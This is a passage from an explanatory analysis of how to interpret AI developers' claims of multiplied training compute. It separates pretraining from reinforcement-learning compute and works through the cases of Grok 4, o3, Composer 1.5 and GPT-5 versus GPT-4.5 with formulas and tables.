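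Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument from prices. AI companies commonly charge five times as much for a token the model generates as for one it processes in the prompt. Companies pay for chip time whether or not the chips are busy, so Nesov suggests that the price gap may reflect a fivefold gap in utilisation. Processing a prompt is similar to pretraining, while RL for reasoning consists largely of generating sequences of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. On that estimate, a developer that used as much chip time for RL as for pretraining, as xAI may have done for Grok 4, would have performed about a fifth as many operations in RL.

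Prices are weak evidence about utilisation, because they also depend on competition and on what customers will pay. Applying the fivefold gap to all of RL also seems too pessimistic, since the update is much like pretraining. Suppose only generation runs at a fifth of pretraining's efficiency. Under the 8N convention, the 2N for generation takes as long as 10N would in pretraining, and the update takes another 6N, so the full 8N takes as long as 16N would in pretraining. RL's overall efficiency is then half that of pretraining, the same ratio as at Epoch AI's midpoints. If the developer discards three rollouts in four, 14N takes as long as 46N would in pretraining, and the ratio falls to 0.3. The ratio approaches Nesov's figure of a fifth only when nearly all the operations are generation.

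The gap may also shrink, because Nesov expects RL utilisation to be higher on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips with about 13 terabytes of memory in total. An eight-chip H200 server has 1.1 terabytes, which leaves little or no room for rollouts alongside a very large model. A developer that moved its RL from H200 servers to the NVL72 could perform a much larger share of the operations its chips are rated for, and a multiple based on chips alone would understate the increase in compute.

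A comment on *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, another LessWrong post, argues that adding the operations for pretraining and RL together becomes misleading once RL takes up a large part of the chip time. If a developer uses 10 million chip-hours for pretraining and then another 10 million for RL at half the utilisation, RL doubles its chip time and its bill but increases its operations by only 50%. The total in FLOP is still correct, and it is the figure to compare with a legal threshold in FLOP, but it is a poor guide to how much of its resources the developer devoted to RL. When xAI or Cursor announces a multiple for RL alone, the multiple could refer to either chip time or operations.

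### What developers have disclosed

Few developers publish separate figures for RL, and those that do mostly give chip-hours. The best-known figures are DeepSeek's, which are broken down in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with RL alone, using 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Creating data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000 chip-hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000, for a total of 147,000. The pretrained model that DeepSeek started from had already taken 2.78 million chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so everything DeepSeek lists for R1 added about 5%.

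It is less clear how much of the 147,000 chip-hours went to RL. The 41,000 chip-hours for R1 include supervised fine-tuning as well as two stages of RL. R1-Zero was a separate model, although it generated some of R1's training data. R1's training alone used 1.5% as many chip-hours as the base model's. DeepSeek also mentions trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, but gives no hours for them. Its table has no separate entry for running graders or tests.

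DeepSeek gives no FLOP figure for R1. If all 142,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and R1 were used for RL, the total would be between 2.5 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, based on Denain and Wu's main range for utilisation. That is about 1–3% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

Other reports give very different proportions. The table lists RL compute in chip-hours, and the last column is that figure divided by the figure for the earlier training in the same row.

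| Model | RL | Earlier training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | Up to 142,000 | 2.78 million (pretraining of DeepSeek-V3) | 0.05 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 113,000, plus an initial run | 977,000 (main pretraining stage) | At least 0.12 |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 763 | About 35,000 (continued pretraining) | 0.02 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, both models | 1,697 | 327 (continued pretraining and fine-tuning) | 5.2 |

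*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of days and chips used, so chip-hours can be calculated. The main pretraining stage took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes. After an initial RL run of about five days, the institute continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips. The ratio in the table is a minimum because it leaves out the initial run, for which the report does not give the number of chips. It also leaves out the trials described in the report, which repeated each stage of post-training to find good settings because the theory of RL is less developed than that of pretraining.

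The 21 extra days of RL for Olmo 3 took 12% as many chip-hours as the main pretraining stage, but only 2–8% as many operations. At a utilisation of 0.05–0.20, the extra RL used between 2.0 and 8.0 × 10^22 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP for the pretraining stage, based on 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens.

The two 2026 reports, on models for Indian languages and Cantonese, do not show how RL compute compares with the compute for pretraining from scratch, because both teams started from pretrained models and left that earlier compute out of their tables. The reports also differ in whether they count failed runs. For the Indian-language model, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* counts only the RL run that led to the release, which stopped after 40 steps, and excludes tests, retries and discarded runs. *CantoneseLLM v2* includes failed attempts, which bring its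 RL total to 2,472 chip-hours. That is 46% more than the successful runs alone and about 7.6 times as much as all the other training the team did.

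## Pretraining multiples and total-training multiples

Musk's claim that Grok 3 had ten times the compute of Grok 2 referred to pretraining, while Cursor's 20-fold figure for Composer 1.5 referred to RL. A total-training multiple compares pretraining and post-training together. To calculate one from either figure, a reader also has to know how much compute the baseline model used for RL relative to pretraining.

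### A weighted average

Suppose the baseline's pretraining took P FLOP and its RL took a share s of that, or sP. The total is then (1 + s)P. (This ignores supervised fine-tuning, which is reasonable as long as fine-tuning takes much less compute than the other two phases.) For the new model, the developer multiplies pretraining by mP and RL by mR, so the new total is mP × P + mR × sP. Dividing the new total by the old one cancels P:

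total-training multiple = (mP + s × mR) ÷ (1 + s)

The total-training multiple is a weighted average of the pretraining and RL multiples. If s is the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute in the baseline, the pretraining multiple has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + s) and the RL multiple has a weight of s ÷ (1 + s). The total therefore falls between the two, closer to the multiple for whichever phase used more compute in the baseline. If RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, the pretraining multiple gets about 99% of the weight.

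The table shows what happens to the total when a developer increases one phase tenfold and leaves the other alone.

| Baseline's RL as a share of pretraining (s) | Total if RL grows tenfold | Total if pretraining grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 1.8 |

The first three figures in the RL column also apply to a single developer that scales up RL three times in a row. Suppose its first model uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 unit for RL, and its next three models use the same pretraining with 10, 100 and 1,000 units of RL. Total training compute rises from 101 units to 110, 200 and then 1,100, so the three steps multiply it by 1.09, 1.8 and 5.5. The developer could announce each step as "ten times the RL compute", although the first adds 9 units and the third adds 900.

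The pattern reverses when only pretraining increases. If RL uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining (s = 0.1), a tenfold increase in pretraining raises the total 9.2 times. If RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase raises the total only 5.5 times. A pretraining multiple was therefore a good approximation of the total multiple when post-training used around a hundredth of pretraining compute, but it becomes less accurate as RL's share grows.

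The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), uses the same arithmetic to explain why the early growth of RL cost so little. He estimated in November 2025 that developers had already scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. That is possible if RL started at around a millionth of the cost of pretraining and grew to match it. Another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord gives as roughly a million. These multiples don't show whether RL is worth its cost, which depends on how much performance improves.

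The formula can also show how much RL compute can grow for a given increase in total compute. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2025. If a developer quadruples its total and spends all of the increase on RL, the RL multiple it can announce depends almost entirely on its starting value of s. RL compute could grow about 300-fold from s = 0.01, 34-fold from s = 0.1 and only sevenfold from s = 1. Epoch AI expected this kind of slowdown. It reasoned that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and could then grow only about as fast as total compute. Large RL multiples followed by small ones could simply mean that RL is no longer a small part of training.

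The total can even fall while RL grows, if the developer cuts pretraining by enough. (Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less training compute in total for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.)

Developers sometimes disclose how much RL the new model had relative to its own pretraining. If that ratio is r, the formula becomes

total-training multiple = mP × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + s)

This version is often easier to use, because s is usually small enough to make little difference. All the shares have to be in the same unit, and the answer will be in that unit too.

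### From Grok 3 to Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with a livestream in which its staff made several different claims about compute. Musk said that the company had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, quotes his conclusion: "It's 100 times more training than Grok 2". A colleague, whom Buntz identifies as the research scientist Tony Wu, added an important qualification. According to the machine transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), he said that there were two types of training compute. The increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 was in pretraining, and from Grok 3 to Grok 4 xAI had put its compute into reasoning and RL.

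xAI also showed a chart, which Ord reproduces, with pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange. It shows the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and about as much RL as pretraining for Grok 4. So xAI labelled the phases, which is more than most developers do, but it gave no amounts of compute and no unit. The size of the RL increase comes from what xAI said about it. The Information reported, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, that the company had spent ten times as much computational power on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

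These statements are enough to calculate a total. If Grok 4's RL matched its pretraining and was ten times Grok 3's, then Grok 3's RL was a tenth of its pretraining. The pretraining multiple is 1, the RL multiple is 10 and s is 0.1:

(1 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ (1 + 0.1) = 2 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.8

By xAI's own account, then, total training compute did not quite double. That result depends mostly on Grok 4's RL using about as much compute as its pretraining, and on pretraining compute not having grown since Grok 3. It hardly depends on the tenfold figure. If Grok 3 had used no RL at all, the RL multiple would be infinite, but total compute would still only have doubled.

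The calculation is less secure on the question of units. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so if the bars in the chart stand for chip-hours, Grok 4's RL involved fewer operations than its pretraining. With RL utilisation at half that of pretraining, which is the ratio between the midpoints of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, the RL in operations was 0.05 of pretraining for Grok 3 and 0.5 for Grok 4. The total-training multiple is then

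(1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.05) ≈ 1.4

| RL utilisation ÷ pretraining utilisation | Grok 3 total (pretraining = 1) | Grok 4 total | Multiple in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 (lowest in Denain and Wu's main range) | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.1 |
| 1/5 (Nesov's estimate from prices) | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 (midpoints) | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.4 |
| 1 (or the chart already shows operations) | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 4/3 (highest in Denain and Wu's main range) | 1.13 | 2.33 | 2.1 |

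Even the most generous row gives little more than a doubling.

The table assumes that xAI ran RL equally efficiently for both models, which may be wrong. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the written announcement, says that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times more compute-efficient. xAI doesn't explain how it measured this or whether the tenfold figure accounts for it. If the whole improvement was in how many operations each chip performed during RL, and Grok 4's RL utilisation was still half that of pretraining, a tenfold rise in chip-hours would be a 60-fold rise in RL operations. The total-training multiple would only rise from 1.43 to 1.49, because RL was such a small part of Grok 3's total.

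Musk's "100 times" is harder to defend. He multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in RL, but two multiples can be multiplied together like this only if they measure the same thing. If Grok 4's pretraining was ten times Grok 2's and its RL was as large as its pretraining, its total was at most 20 times Grok 2's pretraining alone. The multiple would be a little lower if Grok 2's post-training is included, and about 15 if RL ran at half the utilisation of pretraining and compute is counted in operations. For the total to be 100 times Grok 2's, Grok 4 would have needed about nine times as much RL as pretraining, far more than the chart shows.

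The written announcement is more careful than Musk was, but vaguer. In a section about RL, xAI says the training run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". This most naturally refers to RL compute, but xAI doesn't specify the training phase or the earlier model there. xAI also says it ran RL "at pretraining scale" on 200,000 chips. That could mean that RL used as much compute as pretraining, or only that it ran on a cluster of the size normally used for pretraining.

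At least one outlet took the claim to be about total training compute. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that training Grok 4 had taken more than ten times as much processing power as training the previous version. A rough check suggests that this is far too high. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. If that was ten times Grok 3's total, Grok 3 would have taken about 25 million H100-hours, or only ten days on the 100,000 H100s that xAI had when it opened Colossus. With a multiple of 1.8, Grok 3 would have taken 135 million H100-hours, or about eight weeks. Eight weeks is much easier to believe for a model that xAI presented as a record-breaking pretraining run. This check isn't independent evidence, though, because Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption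 about how much xAI had scaled up from there. It also relied largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague".

At the launch, xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba also said, in Buntz's account, that Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival model. This claim and the comparison to Grok 3 can both be true only if Grok 3 and the rival with the most RL compute had similar amounts. To make the claim, xAI would also have needed to know how much RL its rivals had done, which they hadn't published.

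### From o1 to o3

o1 and o3 are two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. In April 2025, in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". (Inference is the use of a finished model, so the second half of the claim is about how long the model thinks when it answers.) The phrase "training compute" would normally include pretraining. But the heading above the passage is about scaling RL, and the same sentence compares the work to the earlier scaling of pretraining, "this time in RL".

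OpenAI also showed a chart in its launch video plotting scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against compute for successive versions of o1 and o3. On the chart, the final o3 has ten times the compute of the final o1. Epoch AI notes that the presenters didn't explain what kind of compute the axis measured, but concludes that it was almost certainly RL. One reason is that the earliest o1 on the chart scores about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, even though the best models had struggled with AIME until late 2024. Ord puts the pretraining compute of such models at about 10^25 FLOP. If o3's total was of that order, a ten-thousandth of it would be 10^21 FLOP, less than a twentieth of what the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took. A model with that little training would be unlikely to solve any AIME problems. Epoch AI also points out that if the axis showed total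 compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 that had barely started pretraining.

The total reading also fails on arithmetic unless something besides RL compute changed. If o3 had the same amount of pretraining as o1, a tenfold total would require 100 times o1's RL compute if s was 0.1 for o1, or 910 times if s was 0.01. In either case, o3's RL compute would be at least nine times its pretraining compute.

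So the order of magnitude is very likely a multiple of RL compute. The increase in total training compute depends on how much of o1's training compute went to RL, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in RL compute would raise the total if o1 had the same RL share as each of the other reasoning models listed.

| Model whose RL share stands in for o1's | RL as a share of pretraining | Total-training multiple |
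|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.0001 | Under 1.001 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 0.01 | Under 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1, from the chip-hours DeepSeek published | 0.01–0.03 | 1.1–1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, from an earlier outside estimate | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The shares for the Microsoft and Nvidia models come from Epoch AI, which doubts that they are a good guide to o1. Before RL, both companies fine-tuned their models on reasoning that other reasoning models had written, so the models needed less RL to reach a high score. OpenAI couldn't do the same because it was developing the method.

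DeepSeek-R1 is a better comparison because it scored about as well as o1, but the two figures for it are far apart. The higher one comes from Ege Erdil's estimate, cited by Epoch AI, that R1's RL used 6 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's later published chip-hours imply no more than about 10^23 FLOP at the utilisation Denain and Wu assume, so Erdil's estimate is at least six times too high if those hours are complete. The lower figures for R1 also fit better with Ord's view, in late 2025, that OpenAI's RL compute had not quite matched its pretraining compute. If that was true of o3, then o1's RL used less than a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, and total training compute grew by a factor of less than 1.8 from o1 to o3.

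Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI that every company was still spending little on RL and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI puts the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3 at around $6 million. For a model with that pretraining cost, this tenfold increase in RL spending would raise the total cost by about 15%. It isn't clear whether Amodei had a particular model in mind, and o1 probably cost more than V3 to pretrain, which would make the percentage smaller.

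This assumes that OpenAI used as much pretraining compute for o3 as for o1. OpenAI didn't say so in the announcement, and the assumption matters more to the total than the tenfold increase in RL compute. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, and OpenAI had built o3 on a model with twice as much pretraining, the total would have grown 2.1 times, with almost all of the increase coming from pretraining.

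### From Composer 1 to Composer 1.5

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) gives more detail. Cursor says that it built the model "by scaling reinforcement learning 20x further on the same pretrained model", so the pretraining multiple is 1 and the RL multiple is 20. From those two numbers alone, the total multiple could be anywhere from just over 1 to nearly 20. Cursor also says that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model, which narrows the range.

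If post-training was essentially all RL, then 20s is greater than 1, so s is greater than 0.05. The total-training multiple is therefore at least

(1 + 0.05 × 20) ÷ (1 + 0.05) = 2 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.9

The page's description says "over 20x", which would raise this minimum slightly. A 40-fold increase, for example, would give at least 1.95.

There is no such limit at the upper end, because Cursor doesn't say by how much post-training exceeded pretraining. If post-training was twice as large as pretraining, the total grew 2.7 times. If it was five times as large, the total grew 4.8 times. Cursor would probably have mentioned a fivefold difference, and "even surpasses" sounds more like a narrow one, so a total of two or three times seems more likely than ten, though this is a guess based on how companies write announcements.

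The minimum of 1.9 also assumes that post-training was nearly all RL and that Cursor was comparing operations. If Cursor also did other post-training for each model, using a fifth as much compute as pretraining, then RL for Composer 1.5 only had to reach four fifths of pretraining for the claim to be true, and the minimum falls to 1.6. If Cursor was instead comparing chip-hours, and RL ran at half the utilisation of pretraining, the minimum in operations is about 1.5.

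The comparison also depends on the base model, which Cursor didn't name in the announcement. RL compute can exceed pretraining compute much more easily when the base model is small. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash with about a quarter of the compute it used for V4-Pro, so an RL run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be twice V4-Flash's pretraining compute and half V4-Pro's. When post-training compute exceeds pretraining compute, the reason may be that the developer did a lot of RL or that it chose a base model that took little compute to pretrain.

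Cognition, another company that makes AI coding tools, made a similar claim a few weeks later, in March 2026, but didn't say how its RL compute compared with its pretraining compute. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) says that the company had improved its RL methods and expanded its infrastructure "to unlock two orders of magnitude more compute" since training SWE-1.5. SWE-1.6 uses the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, so the pretraining multiple is again 1. If RL compute grew 100-fold, total compute grew by 10% when s is 0.001, doubled when s is 0.01, and grew tenfold when s is 0.1. "Unlock" might also refer to the compute available to Cognition rather than the compute it used for SWE-1.6, which was still in training at the time. Cursor's claim has a smaller multiple but is more informative because it includes the comparison with pretraining.

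### What each multiple establishes

The table shows what a reader can conclude from each kind of claim. As before, s is the baseline's RL compute as a share of its pretraining compute. The last column assumes that all compute is measured in the same unit.

| The developer's claim | What it establishes | What it bounds | The number that would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining grew by mP | Growth in pretraining only | The total grew by at least mP ÷ (1 + s) | The new model's RL as a share of its pretraining, if the baseline had little RL |
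| RL grew by mR on the same pretrained model | Growth in RL only | The total grew by between 1 and mR | The baseline's RL share, s |
| RL grew by mR on the same pretrained model and now exceeds pretraining | Growth in RL, and that RL is more than half the total | The total grew by between 2mR ÷ (1 + mR) and mR | The exact ratio of the new model's RL to its pretraining |
| The total grew by M | Growth in pretraining and RL together | At least one phase grew by M or more, and pretraining by at most M × (1 + s) | The new model's RL share, if the baseline had little RL |

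Grok 3 is an example of the first row. Its pretraining multiple was 10, and xAI's later chart implies that its RL used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. If Grok 2 had very little RL, Grok 3's total training compute was about 11 times Grok 2's, slightly more than Musk claimed in January 2025. For Grok 4, a tenfold claim that covered only RL was more than five times the total-training multiple.

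No row covers an RL multiple for a model with new pretraining. In that case a reader needs both s and the pretraining multiple, and OpenAI gave neither for o3.

The last row applies to the larger model that Cursor and SpaceXAI are training with "10x more total compute". A total is the most useful multiple for questions about budgets or legal thresholds, but it doesn't show how the developer divided the increase. Suppose the baseline used equal amounts of compute for pretraining and RL. A tenfold total could then come from growing both phases tenfold, from growing pretraining 19-fold and leaving RL unchanged, or from the reverse. The resulting models would be quite different, both in what they had learned and in how much they cost to run.

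A developer who says only "ten times more compute" has not specified which part of training the multiple applies to. If pretraining compute grew tenfold and the baseline had little RL, total training compute grew at least nine- or tenfold. If only RL compute grew tenfold, the total may have grown by a few per cent.

In most of these cases, the most useful extra number is the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute in the new model. A developer could publish this ratio without revealing the total compute, the model's size or the amount of training data. xAI's chart for Grok 4 nearly showed it and lacked only a unit on its axis.

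## Estimating a ratio from outside: GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The developers of Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 gave at least one multiple to start from. OpenAI gave none for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. In September, Epoch AI nevertheless argued that OpenAI had very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. To compare the two, an outsider has to estimate each model's training compute separately, from different evidence, and then divide one estimate by the other.

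### Why a newer model might take less compute

Epoch AI's claim covers only the final training run, the computation that directly produced the released model. (It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, because the company's research spending was rising.)

Around September 2024, developers found new reasoning methods. With these, according to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because post-training was still so small. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the training cost from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pretraining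 a rough estimate because the data are limited and the saving varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks the company had neither the time nor the spare compute. RL requires a lot of experimentation, which takes more compute on a larger model, and suitable tasks and data take time to create. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

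A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it, a technique called distillation. But running costs were clearly a problem for GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) reported at its launch that OpenAI hadn't decided whether to keep offering the model to outside developers in the long term, because it was so expensive to run.

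A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly what the old pattern required for GPT-5, would have occupied about half of them for three months. A shortage explains why GPT-5's run wasn't much larger than GPT-4.5's, but not why it was smaller, since OpenAI had already managed a run of GPT-4.5's size. The article isn't independent support for Epoch AI's argument, because its author copy-edited Epoch AI's piece and used it as a key source.

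### GPT-4.5, from its chips

For GPT-4.5, the best evidence is about hardware. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third party's estimate. Its 10th and 90th percentiles were 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 90 and 165 days.

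At the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 30%, the low figures give

40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 0.92 × 10^26 FLOP

and the high figures give 4.2 × 10^26. This range is wider than it needs to be, because it combines two low values at one end and two high values at the other. If the number of chips and the length of the run are independent, and the errors in each are equally likely to multiply or divide by a given factor, the middle of the range is about 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. There is then only about a 4% chance that the true figure is below 0.92 × 10^26. The range would be narrower still if a larger cluster tended to mean a shorter run.

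The calculation assumes 30% utilisation, the bottom of Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50%. At 50%, all the figures would be two thirds higher. There are reasons to choose a low value. Lockwood reproduces parts of a recorded discussion in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI spread the run over several. Communication between clusters can slow training. The team also described failures, and said they at first expected the run to finish in about two years, before fixes brought the date closer. But because the run used several clusters, the estimated number of chips might be too low if it covers only those at Goodyear.

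Epoch AI's illustrations of the cost imply different points in this range. At $2 per H100-hour, $200 million of pretraining buys 100 million chip-hours, or about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation. In a footnote to the same article, Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million. That would buy up to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, compiled around mid-2025, has a lower estimate for GPT-4.5 of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, labeled "low-precision". The figure appears to come from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knew, then used the curve to estimate compute from the new model's score. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. An error of 2.2 would be enough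 to raise 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so the two estimates don't really conflict.

The hardware estimate is better for this comparison. A method based on benchmark scores will underestimate the compute of any model that scored poorly for its size, as GPT-4.5 may well have. You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI's documentation advises leaving score-based estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute, because the estimates are derived from the scores. Epoch AI also did not use the method for reasoning models, so it offers no score-based estimate for GPT-5.

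### GPT-5, from its price and speed

For GPT-5, Epoch AI started from the model's probable size. A model's price and speed both depend on its number of active parameters, so an outsider can guess its size by comparing its price and speed with those of models whose size is public. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow extends this method to o1 and o3, and says Epoch AI had already used it to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet.

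Prices are only loosely related to size, though. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. For GPT-5 it charged $1.25 and $10. GPT-4.5 was 60 times as expensive for input but 15 times as expensive for output, and the two models can't differ in size by both factors. Comparisons with GPT-4o also vary. Fortune put GPT-4.5's prices at 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's, while Lockwood, using a version of GPT-4o with higher prices, got 10 to 15 times.

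A price is better at setting an upper limit on a model's size, if the developer isn't selling at a loss. Suppose OpenAI ran GPT-5 on H100s that cost $2 an hour and processed input at 40% utilisation. Each dollar would buy about 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP, so the $1.25 price of a million input tokens would cover 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, OpenAI would break even with about 450 billion active parameters. With 100 billion, a million input tokens would cost OpenAI about 28 cents, less than a quarter of the price. Newer chips could raise the break-even size well above 450 billion, and they would also make a large model run faster. GPT-5's price and speed make a very large model unlikely, but they are consistent with a range of sizes.

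Epoch AI settled on about 100 billion active parameters. It also assumed that OpenAI used at least 30 trillion training tokens, which is close to what DeepSeek later reported for its V4 models. The 6ND rule then gives

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

as a minimum for a model of that size. Epoch AI's median estimate for pretraining was higher, near 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 50 trillion tokens.

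The total also includes RL, and there is little evidence of how much compute that took. For OpenAI's models from o1 to the first version of o3, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model. OpenAI presumably did more RL for GPT-5, and xAI's chart for Grok 4, from a month earlier, shows RL using as much compute as pretraining. A range of 10% to 100% of pretraining compute seems reasonable for GPT-5's RL, which puts the model's total between 3.3 and 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

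That is 1.6 to 2.9 times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. It fits the wider pattern Epoch AI describes, in which most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Most of those models are also closed, so their totals are estimates too.

### Dividing one estimate by the other

The table divides GPT-5's total by GPT-4.5's. It holds GPT-5's pretraining at 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

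| GPT-5's RL as a share of its pretraining | GPT-4.5 at 0.92 × 10^26 | GPT-4.5 at 2.0 × 10^26 | GPT-4.5 at 4.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 200% | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

If GPT-5's RL used between 10% and 100% as much compute as its pretraining, GPT-5 took between 0.08 and 0.65 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. For GPT-5 to have taken more, its RL would have to have used more than twice as much compute as its pretraining if GPT-4.5 was at the low end of its range, and more than about 5.6 times as much at the middle estimate. Even with the lower estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, the ratio is 0.52 to 0.94.

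The weak point is the fixed figure for GPT-5's pretraining. If OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 on 50 trillion tokens and used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, GPT-5's training compute would match the low estimate for GPT-4.5 at about 150 billion active parameters and the middle estimate at about 330 billion. Both sizes are below the 450 billion break-even point in the example above, so price alone doesn't rule them out.

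A ratio is usually less certain than either of the estimates in it. If one estimate is twice the true value and the other is half, the ratio is wrong by a factor of four. Errors can also offset each other, so the typical result is not that bad. If the first estimate is good to within a factor of a, the second to within a factor of b, and the errors are independent, the ratio is good to within a factor of r, where

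(log r)² = (log a)² + (log b)²

Epoch AI is 90% confident that the estimates labeled "Confident" in its database are within a factor of 3 of the true value, those labeled "Likely" within a factor of 10, and those labeled "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The formula gives the uncertainty in a ratio of two such estimates.

| Labels of the two estimates | Uncertainty in each | Uncertainty in the ratio |
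|---|---|---|
| Both Confident | 3 and 3 | 4.7 |
| Confident and Likely | 3 and 10 | 13 |
| Both Likely | 10 and 10 | 26 |
| Both Speculative | 31 and 31 | About 130 |

If an outsider calculates a tenfold multiple from two "Confident" estimates, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 2 to 47. With two "Likely" estimates, the outsider can't be sure that compute rose at all.

The same method gives a rough probability that Epoch AI has the order of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 right. If GPT-5's pretraining estimate is good to within a factor of 3, and the ranges for RL and for GPT-4.5's chips and days are all 10th to 90th percentiles, the median ratio of GPT-5's compute to GPT-4.5's is 0.23, with a 90% range of 0.06 to 0.9. There is then about a 4% chance that GPT-5 took more compute. That chance rises to about 16% if the pretraining estimate is only good to within a factor of 10. "Very likely"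 is fair in the first case and a little strong in the second. In both cases, the order is much more certain than the size of the gap.

### When shared assumptions cancel

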